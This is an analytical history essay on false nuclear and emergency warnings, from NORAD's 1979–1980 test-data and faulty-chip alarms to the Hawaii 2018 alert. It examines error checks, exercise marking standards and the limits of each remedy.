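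GAO's reasoning holds for software testing. A simulated attack that engineers run only in a separate building cannot appear on the displays in Cheyenne Mountain, whatever went wrong inside the 427M on 9 November. This is an advantage because Hartinger's investigators could not reproduce the fault. GAO's conclusion is too broad for exercises and tests of the whole chain, which still used the live system. If the unknown fault was still there, moving the software tests to Colorado Springs did not repair it.

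Four years later, Bowsher told Congress that NORAD had addressed the deficiencies behind the failures of 1979 and 1980, but that "false events have not stopped". His statement is consistent with GAO's prediction about test data, because he was speaking of false events in general and did not attribute any of the new ones to test data. A false event can also begin with a sensor that misreads something natural or with a broken component, and no test facility prevents either. GAO had itself warned in 1981 that sensors would go on producing false indications of launches, since nobody can build a system that covers every exception.

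There is less evidence that the remedy succeeded. Smith reports that no "anomalous incident" has occurred in any test or exercise that the Test Control office has overseen since 1980. This is the office's own claim, and Smith's article contains an error about the 1979 alarm. It says the command centres notified the president, but Carter complained that nobody had told him. Bowsher did not mention another warning caused by simulated data in his public testimony, but he gave Congress the detailed findings in a closed session. No further warning of this kind is known, but no independent public audit confirms that there have been none.

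Bowsher also criticized the 427M for lacking "a separation of functions", by which he meant separating the system's functions from one another, not test data from live data. The General Accounting Office's *Attack Warning* (1986), drawing on an Air Force study, explained that the software for missile warning, air defence, battle staff support and control of the system itself all ran on the same processor. Over time these functions had become so entangled that many software changes took 18 to 24 months, and the Air Force acknowledged that the entanglement added unnecessary risk whenever programmers installed a change.

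A change to the air defence software could upset missile warning, so engineers also had to test functions they had not meant to change. The Off-Site Test Facility let them do this safely, but they could still miss faults, which then entered the live system when they installed the new version.

### Test facilities after the 427M

The Air Force planned to replace NORAD's part of the system between 1989 and 1992, using separate computers for different missions. The Granite Sentry plan called for a full copy of the new system, built away from the command post, that could connect to the test version of the 427M. Engineers could then test the old and new equipment together without connecting either test system to the live one. Conoley described this as the most realistic testing possible short of the operational environment.

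The last stage of testing still took place inside Cheyenne Mountain. The first part of Granite Sentry, for air defence, was designed to run alongside the 427M so that operators could choose between the two. In 1987 the Air Force postponed the new missile warning computers until 1992, partly because it did not want too many programmes under test there at once.

By 1991 there was an off-site test facility at Peterson Air Force Base, near Colorado Springs. According to the General Accounting Office's *Attack Warning* (1991), both the facility and Cheyenne Mountain held working equipment for the new space defence system. The facility may have been the 1980 one or its successor.

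Testing away from live operations caught faults. A new unit for controlling communications lines failed to meet its specifications in twelve respects. The contractor corrected these faults, and the unit passed a second round of tests in a laboratory before the Air Force installed it in the mountain in August 1990. The Air Force also halted the second phase of Granite Sentry in March 1990 because development tests had exposed serious problems.

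Training received less attention than software. The 1980 facility was for developing and testing changes to the 427M, and crews kept practising on operational equipment. The regional centres that directed interceptor aircraft had too few consoles and radio guidance channels for realistic exercises, and in 1986 the General Accounting Office found no approved plans to buy more consoles. Those centres dealt with bombers rather than missiles, but they are an example of training and daily operations competing for the same consoles.

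Responsibility for the whole system also remained unsettled. Conoley explained that the System Integration Office could enforce its standards only by refusing to certify a new system. In July 1990 the Air Force's inspector general found that no single organisation was responsible for making the new systems work together. The Defense Department told the General Accounting Office that two Air Force commands reviewed all changes to the warning systems every month, and it promised to appoint a single integrator by May 1991.

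## Why did test data and test messages cause false warnings again in 1980?

NORAD's Off-Site Test Facility did not open until the end of September 1980. In the seven months before that, the warning system produced false warnings on at least five days. On 5 and 6 March, sensors sent test data as though it were live. On 28 May, 3 June and 6 June, a failing chip at NORAD altered line-check messages so that they reported missiles.

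The new facility would probably not have prevented any of these false warnings, because the March tests needed the real sensors and lines, and the chip was part of the live equipment.

### The tests of 5 and 6 March

On 5 March engineers were checking the western Pave Paws radar, which was not yet in service, while a NORAD general watched. According to a Joint Chiefs of Staff memo, two simulations ran without trouble. At 19.44 Greenwich time the engineers started another simulation tape, and the radar's computer classed one simulated target as real. The computer reported the target to NORAD, which convened a missile display conference a minute later and told the participants that the report was false.

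The test on 6 March ran from a satellite ground station through NORAD to Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. The organisers had taken more precautions than anyone had in November 1979. They had given all users 72 hours' notice, turned on "test override" lights in NORAD's command post and opened a voice conference with everyone involved. Another general was also monitoring. Two hours into the test, staff at a data distribution centre told the ground station in Australia to throw a switch. It ended up in the wrong position, and the station sent its test data as real data. NORAD convened a missile display conference four minutes later.

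The Joint Chiefs of Staff's memo blamed the operator in Australia. William Perry, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, wrote his own memo that day, which the Joint Chiefs filed with theirs. He blamed an operator at Buckley, a base in Colorado, for giving Australia the wrong order. An officer who reviewed both memos for the Chairman called the Joint Chiefs' version "poorly written to boot" and advised shelving it, but did not comment on which operator had erred. The disagreement affects the remedy because reading an order back can reveal that an operator misheard it, but an operator who was given the wrong order will read it back correctly and carry it out.

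None of the precautions on 6 March could block data. The notice, the lights, the voice conference and the general all affected what people knew, and the test data was supposed to travel down the line anyway. The switch apparently controlled only whether the equipment sent it as test data or as real data. But unlike the officers in November, everyone who saw the false launch had known for three days that simulated launches were coming, and could ask the others about it on an open line.

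Such a notice protects only the people who have received it. If the organisers had left a headquarters off their list, its officers would have seen an unexplained Soviet launch. On 5 March there was also a simpler protection, because the radar was not in service and nobody was meant to treat its reports as valid.

Perry told the Secretary of Defense that the test procedures ruled out any false alert. He must have meant an alert of forces, since false data had got through two days in a row. The next day he sent Gerald Dinneen, the assistant secretary responsible for command and communications, to NORAD to recommend further corrections. The contractor was to change the radar's software, and NORAD was to change the procedure for the satellite test.

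A week later Hartinger assured the Air Force Chief of Staff that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repeat of the November false alarm. He may have been right about that particular fault, in which simulated data entered NORAD's own computers, but the test data in March came from the sensor sites, where those safeguards may not have applied.

The March route was more dangerous in one respect. Officers had recognized the November attack as false by looking at data that bypassed NORAD's computers. If a satellite ground station sends simulated launches as real, that direct data is also false and matches NORAD's analysis. Only a different kind of sensor can then show the error. Radar would eventually show that no missiles were coming, but for an intercontinental attack that could take a quarter of an hour.

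### Three alarms in ten days

The alarms of May and June did not come from an attack scenario. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo that Brown sent Carter on 7 June, lists the numbers that appeared at each command post. Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), a talking paper by a NORAD captain, names some of the posts where nothing appeared.

| Date | Strategic Air Command | Pentagon | Alternate command center | NORAD |
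|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020 missiles | None | 9,000 | None |
| 3 June | 2, then 200, later 2,020 | 200 | None | None |
| 6 June | 2,000 | 6 | 2,020 | None |

NORAD's own display received its information by a different route and never showed the false numbers, so the officers responsible for judging a warning were the only ones who could not see them.

On 28 May the numbers appeared for about six seconds. Nobody took alert action. NORAD began a technical investigation but had not found the cause when the next alarm came.

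On 3 June, Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and then, 18 seconds later according to Hart and Goldwater, 200. Within two minutes the duty officer had sent the bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed on board. Six minutes after the first false number, the display showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. After another six minutes, the Pentagon's display began to show 200 submarine-launched missiles. Soon it also showed 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had supposedly landed already.

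The Department of Defense explained that the duty officers saw sensor readings on the same boards as the computer's numbers, so they suspected a false alarm from the beginning. Strategic Air Command started the engines anyway, because it took such precautions even when it knew the data was ambiguous. Hart and Goldwater considered this prudent, since bombers still on the ground when missiles land cannot survive, and starting their engines does not send them to attack the Soviet Union.

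The way the alarm ended is harder to defend. The Pentagon's duty officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference when all the command posts were already convinced that the data was false. Hart and Goldwater say he did so to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But convening the conference also started preparations to help forces survive an attack, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack. The National Security Archive reports that it stayed in the air for several hours. The president's airborne command post near Washington taxied into position for takeoff and held there, according to the fact sheet Carter read on 5 June.

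The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false number appeared, and Strategic Air Command ended its alert a minute later. Borning gives the duration as only three minutes and 12 seconds, which cannot cover the whole incident. That figure is closer to the time officers needed to recognize the numbers as false, which Brown told Carter on 13 June was two or three minutes.

Hart and Goldwater also noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had reached that conclusion. They asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began while they were still looking for the source of the stray data.

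### Looking for the fault on live lines

After 3 June, NORAD's engineers restored the computers to that night's configuration and waited for the error to return. They also installed what Budura calls a software trap, a program meant to recognize the error and stop it. The error returned on the afternoon of 6 June, but the trap did not identify it immediately, and the false numbers went out to the other command posts. Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to start their engines.

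GAO described this as a failure during operational testing. NORAD was again running a test on the live warning system while its lines to the other headquarters were still connected, although this test did not involve a simulated attack. All users had received three days' notice of the satellite test in March, but the accounts of 6 June contain no record of similar notice to Strategic Air Command.

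After 3 June, the command posts kept a new secure telephone line open at all times so that an officer could override a false computer display by voice, as Brzezinski had informed Carter. In Budura's timeline, the false missiles appeared at 19.49 by his clock, the alarm sounded for the bomber crews at 19.51, and NORAD gave its negative assessment at about 19.52, when the crews were already moving. The line helped officers agree quickly that the warning was false, but Strategic Air Command's rule did not require them to agree before the command acted. The command ended its alert 17 minutes after the first false number appeared.

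### How a zero became a two

The fault was in the minicomputer that served as the multiplexer and sent the line checks. These checks still had the format of an attack message, with zeros for the number of missiles. According to Hart and Goldwater, a faulty 74175 chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. The positions of the twos and the command post that received them varied at random.

A fault in a single bit could explain why twos appeared. Computers store each digit as a pattern of bits. In the usual codes the last four bits are the digit's value in binary, so 0 ends in 0000 and 2 ends in 0010. If a fault sets the second-to-last bit to one, a zero becomes a two, and the receiving computer cannot detect the change. A 74175 chip holds four bits, so a fault in one of its four positions could have this effect, though this is an illustration and not a finding of the investigators.

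If the bit had been stuck constantly, 000 would have become 222. An intermittent fault that changes only some of the digits can produce 002, 200 or 220. This fits the display at Strategic Air Command on 3 June, which showed two missiles and then 200.

A single changed bit does not explain every number. In binary, 6 ends in 0110 and 9 in 1001, so turning a zero into either takes two changed bits. Perhaps the chip sometimes changed more than one bit, producing the six missiles shown at the Pentagon on 6 June and the 9,000 shown at the alternate command center on 28 May. Borning wrote that the chip filled in random digits. That would also explain these two displays, but then it is odd that nearly all the others contained only zeros and twos.

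Investigators were fairly sure, but not certain, that the chip was at fault. Ford Aerospace and NORAD's engineers named it as the cause, and separate studies ruled out the tarnish on its pins. But in July Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again in tests. The National Security Archive reports that Carter put an exclamation mark beside that statement. The error had returned on 6 June with the whole system running, so later tests may have lacked some condition that made the chip fail.

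The message format was a mistake even apart from the faulty chip. A message meaning "no missiles" differed by only one bit from one meaning "two missiles", and NORAD sent it continuously, so even a rare fault had many chances to produce a warning. According to Borning, the system also used none of the standard methods for detecting errors in these messages. One of the simplest is a parity bit, an extra bit that makes the number of ones in a group even. The pattern 0000 has no ones and 0010 has one, so a parity check would have exposed the change if the equipment had added the parity bit before the digit reached the faulty chip.

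The old format had some merit, because a line check that looked exactly like a warning tested both the wire and whether the equipment at both ends could handle a warning message. A plain status message does not test the equipment in this way, so NORAD lost some assurance when it changed the format and would have had to regain it through announced tests.

### The changes after June

NORAD's new line-check message reported only the state of the communications system. It had no field for the number of missiles, so a faulty bit could garble the message but could not easily turn it into a report of an attack.

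The new format also made it possible to set an alarm for attack messages. Such an alarm would have been useless before, when every routine message looked like a warning. Now that messages in the attack format were exceptional, engineers put monitors on the critical lines to alert NORAD's officers whenever one went out. They also added a display of what the other command posts were receiving.

NORAD installed programs to track each message through its preparation and confirm that the output matched the input. With help from the contractor Bolt, Beranek and Newman, it also added a cyclic redundancy check, a calculation that lets the receiver detect altered data.

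GAO also reported that NORAD's commander now released all outgoing warning messages. This ended the automatic forwarding that Brown had defended as a way to save time in a real attack. A delay would matter most for data from the early warning radars, which the other posts received only through NORAD.

Strategic Air Command changed its rule too, though apparently not at once. On 13 June Brown still told Carter that the bomber force had to go to a higher state of alert on any missile warning, "however unlikely". He explained that some bombers had always been in the air in the 1950s and 1960s, but they now waited on the ground and needed time to get away. According to a memo by Dinneen, the Joint Chiefs' director of operations held a conference call that same day to make sure every command understood the interim procedures. Reviewers declassified the memo in January 2025 but withheld the procedures.

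By late July, according to Budura, Strategic Air Command was to wait until either NORAD expressed enough confidence in the warning or the satellites directly showed a launch. If the satellites were down, Pave Paws could take their place. Hart and Goldwater described the change as interim and said it applied "under most conditions". The new rule would have kept the crews in their barracks on both 3 and 6 June, because the direct data showed no launch on either day.

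GAO expected the changes to messages and transmission to prevent alarms like those of June. That was reasonable even if the chip was not the whole cause, because most of the changes would also have protected against a different faulty component in the same place.

### What a redundancy check cannot detect

In a cyclic redundancy check, the sender treats the bits of a message as one binary number, divides it by a fixed number that the receiver also uses, and sends the remainder with the message. The receiver repeats the division, and if its remainder differs from the one it received, some of the bits changed in transit.

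Suppose a message contains only a three-digit count of missiles, with four bits for each digit, and the divisor is 1011. The sender adds three zeros at the end to make room for the remainder, and divides without carrying or borrowing, as these checks do. A count of 000 leaves the remainder 000, and a count of 200 leaves 111. (Real systems use longer divisors, which miss fewer errors.)

| Case | Count sent | Remainder sent | Count received | Receiver's remainder | Result |
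|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line check, no fault | 000 | 000 | 000 | 000 | Accepted |
| Line check altered on the way | 000 | 000 | 200 | 111 | Rejected |
| Real attack by 200 missiles | 200 | 111 | 200 | 111 | Accepted |
| Simulated attack by 200 missiles | 200 | 111 | 200 | 111 | Accepted |

The messages for the real and simulated attacks are identical bit for bit, so no calculation on the message can distinguish them. A redundancy check tests integrity, which is whether the data arrived as the sender sent it. Determining whether the data came from a missile or a tape requires its provenance, the record of where it came from and what happened to it on the way. The simulated attack of November 1979 could have passed a perfect integrity check at every headquarters that received it.

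Even for integrity, it matters where the sender calculates the remainder. If the multiplexer had calculated it after the chip changed 000 to 200, it would have sent the false count with the correct remainder for 200, and the receiver would have accepted it. The check therefore also needed the programs that followed each message through its preparation.

Adding a field that marks a message as a test solves part of the problem, because real and simulated messages then differ and the redundancy check protects the field. But the check only protects the value that was sent, so if someone sets the field wrongly, the receiver gets an exact copy of the mistake. Modern formats for exercise data have the same weakness. Checking the sender's identity would not have helped on 6 March either, because the data came from the genuine ground station in Australia over its genuine line. The receivers lacked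 a reliable record of what had happened inside the station before the data left it.

The changes made after June can be set against three of the failures. The table is a judgement about how each would have worked, since nobody tested them against these events:

| Change | Faulty chip, June 1980 | Simulated attack in NORAD's computers, November 1979 | Test data from the ground station, 6 March 1980 |
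|---|---|---|---|
| New line-check format | Prevents the warning | No effect | No effect |
| Redundancy check | Catches it, if calculated before the fault | No effect | No effect |
| Alarm and display for outgoing warnings | Show NORAD a warning it did not expect | Show NORAD that the attack has gone out | Show NORAD that the launch has gone out |
| Release by NORAD's commander | Stops it | Stops it only if he doubts it in time | Stops it if he knows about the test |
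| Comparison with direct sensor data | Exposes it | Exposes it | No help from the satellite data, which is itself false |

The cheap technical repairs worked best against the faulty chip. The changes that helped with simulated data made a person check the warning against another source, and on 6 March the most useful source was the test schedule.

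## How is exercise data marked on systems that must also carry real warnings?

After the Off-Site Test Facility opened, NORAD still ran exercises and tests of the whole warning chain on live equipment. An exercise mark is a label, field, prefix or signal that identifies data as not real. If the mark stays attached to the data, even someone who missed an advance notice like the one in March 1980 can recognize a simulated attack.

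Officers can mistake an exercise for a real event, as NORAD's staff briefly did in November 1979, or mistake a real event for an exercise. Advance notice of a test guards against the first error but can encourage the second.

### Why drills and tests stay on live equipment

Organisers can move most practice to a separate system, but some faults exist only in the live one. In October 2017 a Californian authority tried to send a wildfire alert through the national alert gateway, but its access did not work. Antwane Johnson of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the gateway, testified at a hearing in Honolulu in April 2018 that the authority's access had recently changed and nobody had tested it since (Senate Commerce Committee, *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, 2025). Officials can practise sending alerts in FEMA's closed laboratory in Maryland without the public receiving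 them, but a session there would probably not have found this fault, because it was in the authority's access to the live system.

Crews also need to know the equipment they will use. Hawaii's Emergency Management Agency changed its alert software in mid-December 2017 and gave its staff only basic training, which many found inadequate. Bruce Oliveira, a retired brigadier general who investigated the agency's false alert for the state, recommended in *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (2018) that it use a practice computer for drills. This makes routine drills much safer, but doesn't test whether the real terminal will connect that day.

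Staff must also keep watching for real threats during an exercise. In oredigger61's blog series *9-11*, a former member of the 9/11 Commission's staff describes how this worked at the Northeast Air Defense Sector, which guarded the north-eastern United States for NORAD. During an exercise on 10 September 2001, the sector had to cover for its southern neighbour both in the exercise and for real, and it ran in what the staff called "mixed mode". By this account, they had little difficulty keeping exercise and real activity apart.

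### Spoken and written marks

The simplest mark is a spoken phrase. In Hawaii, the organisers of a drill began and ended each message with "exercise, exercise, exercise". The repetition helps a listener who misses a word, and the words at the end help someone who comes in late. Anyone who hears only the middle of the message hears no mark.

According to oredigger61, controllers at the Northeast Air Defense Sector also changed their call sign for the September 2001 exercise, from "Huntress" to "Absence". One officer started to say "Huntress" and corrected himself at once. Controllers repeat a call sign throughout a radio conversation, so it marks far more of the conversation than a prefix does. But this depends on tired people remembering which name they are using that day, and an outsider who doesn't know the code can't tell from the name that the call is part of an exercise.

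Computers need a mark in a fixed place. The clearest public example is in OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010), a standard format for emergency alerts of all kinds. (OASIS is a body that develops technical standards.) Every message must contain a field called "status", with one of five values:

| Status | Meaning for the people and systems that receive the message |
|---|---|
| Actual | Everyone whom the message targets can act on it |
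| Exercise | Only designated exercise participants should act on it |
| System | It supports the internal functions of the alert network |
| Test | It is a technical test, and everyone should disregard it |
| Draft | It is a template or draft, and nobody can act on it yet |

The difference between "Exercise" and "Test" is useful because some people need to respond to an exercise message, rather than disregard it, to get any practice. The sender should also put an identifier for the exercise in the "note" field so participants can tell one exercise from another.

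The status field is required, so a sender has to choose a value, and a receiving program can reject a message that has none. But the program cannot check that the sender chose correctly. A message would still be valid if someone marked a drill "Actual", or marked it "Exercise" but pasted in text that ends with "this is not a drill".

A correct mark can also fail to reach the reader. According to the standard, some devices may display only the headline of an alert. If "Exercise" appears only in the status field, and the device neither acts on that field nor shows it, its owner will read a headline about a missile with no sign that it is a drill. The format was also designed for conversion to and from other systems' formats, and any conversion can lose a field. People also lose marks when they copy a paragraph from an exercise script into a briefing or into a language model's training text.

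Military formats have similar fields. Link 16, the data link that NATO aircraft, ships and command posts use to share what they are tracking, has indicators for exercise and simulated tracks. In Distributed Interactive Simulation, a standard for connecting simulators over a network, the header of every message contains an exercise identifier, a number that distinguishes simultaneous exercises. In MIL-STD-2525D, the American standard for military map symbols, the third digit of each symbol's code is 0 for reality, 1 for exercise and 2 for simulation.

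Using 0 to mean "real" matters if a program fills empty positions with zeros, because an exercise symbol whose mark was forgotten then appears real. If 0 meant "exercise", the same mistake would make a real enemy look simulated. A format that rejects a missing value prevents both errors, but it loses the message, which might have been urgent.

The map symbols also include the "joker", a friendly unit playing a suspect unit in an exercise, and the "faker", a friendly unit playing an enemy. A fighter playing a Soviet bomber is a real aircraft that radar should detect and that could collide with an airliner. Only its hostility is simulated, so neither "real" nor "simulated" fully describes it.

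None of these formats establishes how NORAD marks missile warning messages today. They were made for public alerts, shared tracks, simulators and maps.

### Moorestown, 28 October 1962

Running a simulated attack is riskiest during a crisis in which people expect a real one like it. Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* describes a simulation run during the 1962 missile crisis at a radar in Moorestown, New Jersey, that was watching for missiles from Cuba.

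Shortly before nine in the morning, the radar's operators phoned NORAD to say that a missile from Cuba was about to land near Tampa, Florida. NORAD passed on the alert. Nothing exploded at 9.02, the predicted time of impact. The operators then found that a test tape simulating a launch from Cuba had been running just as a satellite came over the horizon, and that they had confused the two.

A mark on the tape might not have been enough, because the satellite produced a real echo. Operators who knew about the tape could still have been puzzled by an echo that did not come from it. They would normally have received notice of the satellite, but the people who sent those notices had been reassigned during the crisis. Neighbouring radars that should have checked the report were not operating.

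With no other confirmation, NORAD could be certain only after Tampa should have been destroyed, which was too late to protect anyone there. The easiest remedies would have been to keep test tapes off the radar until the crisis was over and to continue sending the satellite notices.

### The wrong tape of 20 February 1971

In 1971, the National Warning Center in Cheyenne Mountain sent a false alert because a technician picked up the wrong tape. The same mistake is popularly blamed for NORAD's 1979 false alarm, but that explanation is probably wrong.

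The centre could order radio and television stations to interrupt their programmes for an emergency message from the president. According to Blakemore's History.com article, the centre tested the system every Saturday over teletype machines in the stations' newsrooms. On 20 February 1971 the teletype operator, W. S. Eberhart, had three tapes, one for the test and two for real emergencies. According to the encyclopaedia article *Emergency Broadcast System*, he used one of the emergency tapes by mistake, and the message went out at 9.33 a.m. Eastern time.

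Les Maupin, a broadcaster in Minot, North Dakota, found a message on his teletype that appeared to be a presidential order to stop normal broadcasting. Prairie Public (2020) reproduces the message, which included the code word "hatefulness" to prove that it was genuine. Stations held a code word for each day, and "hatefulness" matched the word for that day.

The code word protected stations against impostors but not against the real warning centre sending the wrong message. Similarly, a redundancy check cannot detect that an attack is simulated if the data arrives intact. The emergency tape had been prepared for a real alert, so it contained everything a real alert should.

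The timing of the emergency message suggested a mistake. Flawn Williams recalled for the Goethe-Institut that his Chicago television station usually received the Saturday test at about 8.30, which is 9.30 in the east. The emergency message arrived within minutes of the usual test. An editor who noticed this had good reason to suspect that the wrong tape had been used, but the same reasoning would have led that editor to ignore a real attack that began at that time on a Saturday.

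WOWO in Fort Wayne, Indiana, did broadcast the alert. Announcer Bob Sievers told listeners that the government had started its emergency procedure without giving a reason, and begged them not to telephone because the station was trying to find out too. In *The Emergency Broadcast Alert of 1971 That Wasn't*, Carlson treats Fort Wayne as the exception. He reports that officials cancelled the alert with another code word, "impish", and later revised the whole procedure and abolished the code words.

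Abolishing the code words would not by itself have prevented another such mistake, since an operator can pick up the wrong tape with or without them. Keeping the emergency tapes away from the test tape would help more, because an operator doing the weekly routine would then have to get up to fetch an emergency tape.

### Hawaii, 13 January 2018

Hawaii's emergency management agency marked its missile drill by saying "exercise" three times at the start and end of the recorded message. The mark failed because the recording also included the words "this is not a drill."

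Wiley (2018), in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, reconstructed the morning for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The night shift supervisor decided to run an unannounced drill at the change of shift because it would be a difficult time to respond to an attack. He told the incoming day supervisor, who thought the drill was for the departing night crew and so was not in the room to oversee it. The night supervisor then telephoned the day crew, pretending to be Pacific Command, the military headquarters that would confirm a real launch. He played a recording that began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also included the sentence "This is not a drill".

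The officer at the alert terminal later reported hearing that sentence but not the word "exercise". The others in the room heard "exercise" and understood that it was a drill. The officer opened a menu that listed test and live alerts together, and chose a live one. The screen displayed the same prompt it used for tests, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" The officer clicked "yes", and at 8.07 a.m. phones across Hawaii received a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The alert also contained the words "This is not a drill", which this time came from the template for a real attack.

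Wiley and Oliveira disagree about why the recording was contradictory. According to Wiley, the night supervisor departed from the standard drill and used wording from a live alert. But Oliveira wrote that the supervisor's recording followed the script in the checklist manual, and he recommended removing "real world" and "This is not a drill" from that script when crews used it for practice. If so, the manual was at fault, and another supervisor could easily have made the same recording. Oliveira also found that staff had practised the checklist successfully 26 times before. That wording may have been new that morning, or crews may have heard it before and learned to ignore it, which would be a worrying habit in people who must respond to a real attack.

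Investigators also needed some time to establish what the officer had believed. Oliveira said the alert was sent in error. Wiley could not judge whether the officer had meant to send a live alert or had chosen the wrong menu item, because the officer refused to speak to the FCC. The FCC's final report accepted that the officer thought the missile was real, as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error* reported.

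Which remedy would have worked depends on whether the officer chose the wrong item by mistake or believed that a missile was coming. Oliveira proposed that the screen ask more clearly whether the officer wanted to send a "Real World Ballistic Missile Alert". That should stop someone who has chosen the wrong item, but someone who believes that a missile is coming will answer "yes". Nicole McGinnis of the FCC told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert, since only one person in the room had misunderstood. A second approval would have worked in either case.

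The drill left little margin for error. Oliveira's copy of the checklist labels each early step to show whether staff were to perform it or only simulate it. They were to simulate sounding the sirens, calling the counties, making an announcement, disconnecting the power and closing the steel doors. Only one of these steps was labelled "Actual": activating the Emergency Alert System, which could frighten the whole state. The drill was supposed to end in a harmless test message, but the officer used the same terminal, login and menu as for a real attack. Wiley found that other agencies commonly put live alerts behind a separate login or in a separate program, and that some software also used colours and watermarks to distinguish live alerts from tests.

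### How one mistake looked like several warnings

A military duty officer then saw the false alert and sounded the sirens at Pearl Harbor and at a communications station in Wahiawa. Rear Admiral Patrick Piercey, director of operations at Pacific Command (PACOM), told the Senate Commerce Committee that the officer should have checked with another duty officer first. A television station meanwhile displayed "PACOM confirms", which Representative Colleen Hanabusa attributed to the sirens.

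A resident of Honolulu could therefore receive the alert on a phone, hear a military siren and read on television that the military had confirmed the attack. All three warnings came from one officer's click, and nobody along the way had consulted a sensor, so none was independent confirmation of an attack. Pacific Command had detected no missile, and its operations centre had not received the alert directly because its equipment could not receive the text messages.

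Piercey did not want to discourage duty officers from acting on their own judgement. A real attack may not follow the written procedure, and an officer who waits for every approval could be too late. That is a fair argument for letting someone sound a siren, but a weaker one for skipping a call to another duty officer, who might have known within seconds that no missile had been launched.

The agency cancelled the alert at 8.12, which stopped further transmission but sent nothing to people who had already received it. It posted a correction on social media at 8.20 but did not send one through the alert system until 8.45, 38 minutes after the alarm, as the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* records. The staff had no prepared message for a false alarm, and they wrongly believed they needed to consult FEMA before choosing the type of message.

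The agency suspended its missile drills and introduced a two-person rule for both tests and real alerts, according to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018). It also prepared a correction message and asked its supplier to separate testing from live alerts. Supervisors would receive advance notice of every drill. Advance notice is a sensible compromise, because drills can still surprise the crew while someone in charge knows that the attack is simulated.

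Civil Beat's *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice On Alert Drills* (2018) reported that the FCC advised other agencies not to use "this is not a drill" in their drills. The phrase is useful for marking real events only if nobody uses it in an exercise. When organisers add it to make a drill more convincing, people have less reason to believe it during an attack.

### Real hijackings during an exercise, 11 September 2001

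On the morning of 11 September 2001, the Northeast Air Defense Sector was several days into an exercise, Vigilant Guardian, and was expecting a simulated crisis. Lieutenant Colonel Dawne Deskins began her shift hoping the exercise would be livelier than the day before, according to the 2002 news report *Amid Crisis Simulation, 'We Were Suddenly No-Kidding Under Attack'*. Oredigger61 recounts that the scenario on 9 September had included terrorists in control of an aircraft that exploded on the runway at Bangor, Maine.

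At about 8.37 a.m. an air traffic controller in Boston telephoned the sector about a hijacked airliner. Jeremy Powell, who took the call, asked, "Is this real world or exercise?" The controller said it was not an exercise or a test. According to oredigger61, this settled within seconds whether the hijacking was real.

Powell was right to ask. The exercise had included a simulated terrorist aircraft two days earlier, so a call about a hijacking could easily have been the next part of the scenario, and someone who assumed so might have lost minutes. Asking also has an advantage over listening for a phrase, because a recording can't answer a question. But it works only if exercise participants have to answer truthfully. If the organisers let them insist that the event is real, their answer is no more reliable than "This is not a drill" was in Hawaii.

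Removing the exercise data took longer. Nobody was sending exercise messages to the sector's operations floor when the hijackings began, but the simulated radar feed was still on. At about 9.30, nearly an hour after Boston's call, simulated data apparently began to appear on the radar screens. An officer, probably Major Nasypany, ordered the controllers to "turn the sim switches off", according to oredigger61's account of the recordings. At about 10.12 an officer in Cheyenne Mountain, where exercise data was still arriving, telephoned the sector to ask it to stop the data. The captain who answered was trying to find more fighters and gave him another number to call, according to oredigger61.

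The switches were a good remedy because they let a controller clear simulated aircraft from the screen with one action and keep the real ones. They work only if the data reliably marks which aircraft are simulated. They would also hide a real aircraft that had been given an exercise mark by mistake, and the controller would see no sign of the error.

The former Commission staff member thinks the exercise did not delay the response, and writes that the Commission's staff reached the same conclusion. Vigilant Guardian had put key people in position, and the day's training meant that tanker aircraft were available to refuel the fighters. *Exercise Jump-Starts Response to Attacks*, a 2002 magazine report, adds that NORAD's director of operations was already inside Cheyenne Mountain for the exercise and quickly approved the fighters' launch. The evidence favours this view, because the initial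 doubt lasted only seconds and the extra staff were useful all morning.

But the sector was lucky that the simulated feed appeared when everyone already knew about the real attack. If it had been running at 8.37, while controllers searched for a real airliner that had stopped identifying itself, the false aircraft on the screens could have caused more than a moment's annoyance.

### How far to trust an unmarked warning

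Exercises are much more common than nuclear attacks, so an officer can still receive a misleading warning even when exercise data is marked very reliably. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose a command post receives 10,000 indications of an attack over many years. One is real and has no exercise mark. The other 9,999 come from exercises, and 99.9% of these carry a mark, while the rest have lost it.

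| | Real | Exercise | Chance that one of them is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All indications | 1 | 9,999 | 0.01% |
| Those without a mark | 1 | About 10 | About 9% |
| Those without a mark that a second sensor confirms | 0.99 | About 0.01 | About 99% |

In the second row, the marks fail only once in a thousand times, but there are so many exercises that about ten exercise indications lose their marks, compared with one real attack. An officer who assumed that "unmarked" meant "real" would be wrong about ten times out of eleven.

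The last row assumes a second sensor that confirms 99% of real attacks and only 0.1% of stray exercise indications. Averaged over many repetitions of the same history, the real attack produces 0.99 confirmed indications and the exercises about 0.01, so a confirmed indication is almost certainly real.

Marks are worth improving, but better marks alone would help much less than a good second sensor. Even if marking failures fell tenfold, so that 99.99% of exercise indications were marked, about one would still arrive unmarked, and an unmarked indication would have an even chance of being real.

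The sensor must be independent, however. Suppose simulated data can enter its line too, as happened at the satellite ground station in March 1980, and the sensor therefore confirms half of the stray exercise indications. Five false indications would then pass the check, and when an officer saw both displays agree, the chance that the indication was real would be only about 17%.

Suspending exercises also has a large effect. With 99 exercise indications instead of 9,999, and the original marks, an average of only about 0.1 would lose its mark. An unmarked indication would then have about a 91% chance of being real, even before anyone checked a second sensor. This supports keeping test tapes off radars during a crisis, which would have been wise at Moorestown. However, a crew that stops practising may be less ready, and suspending tests can leave a fault in the live system undiscovered when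 commanders most need to find it.

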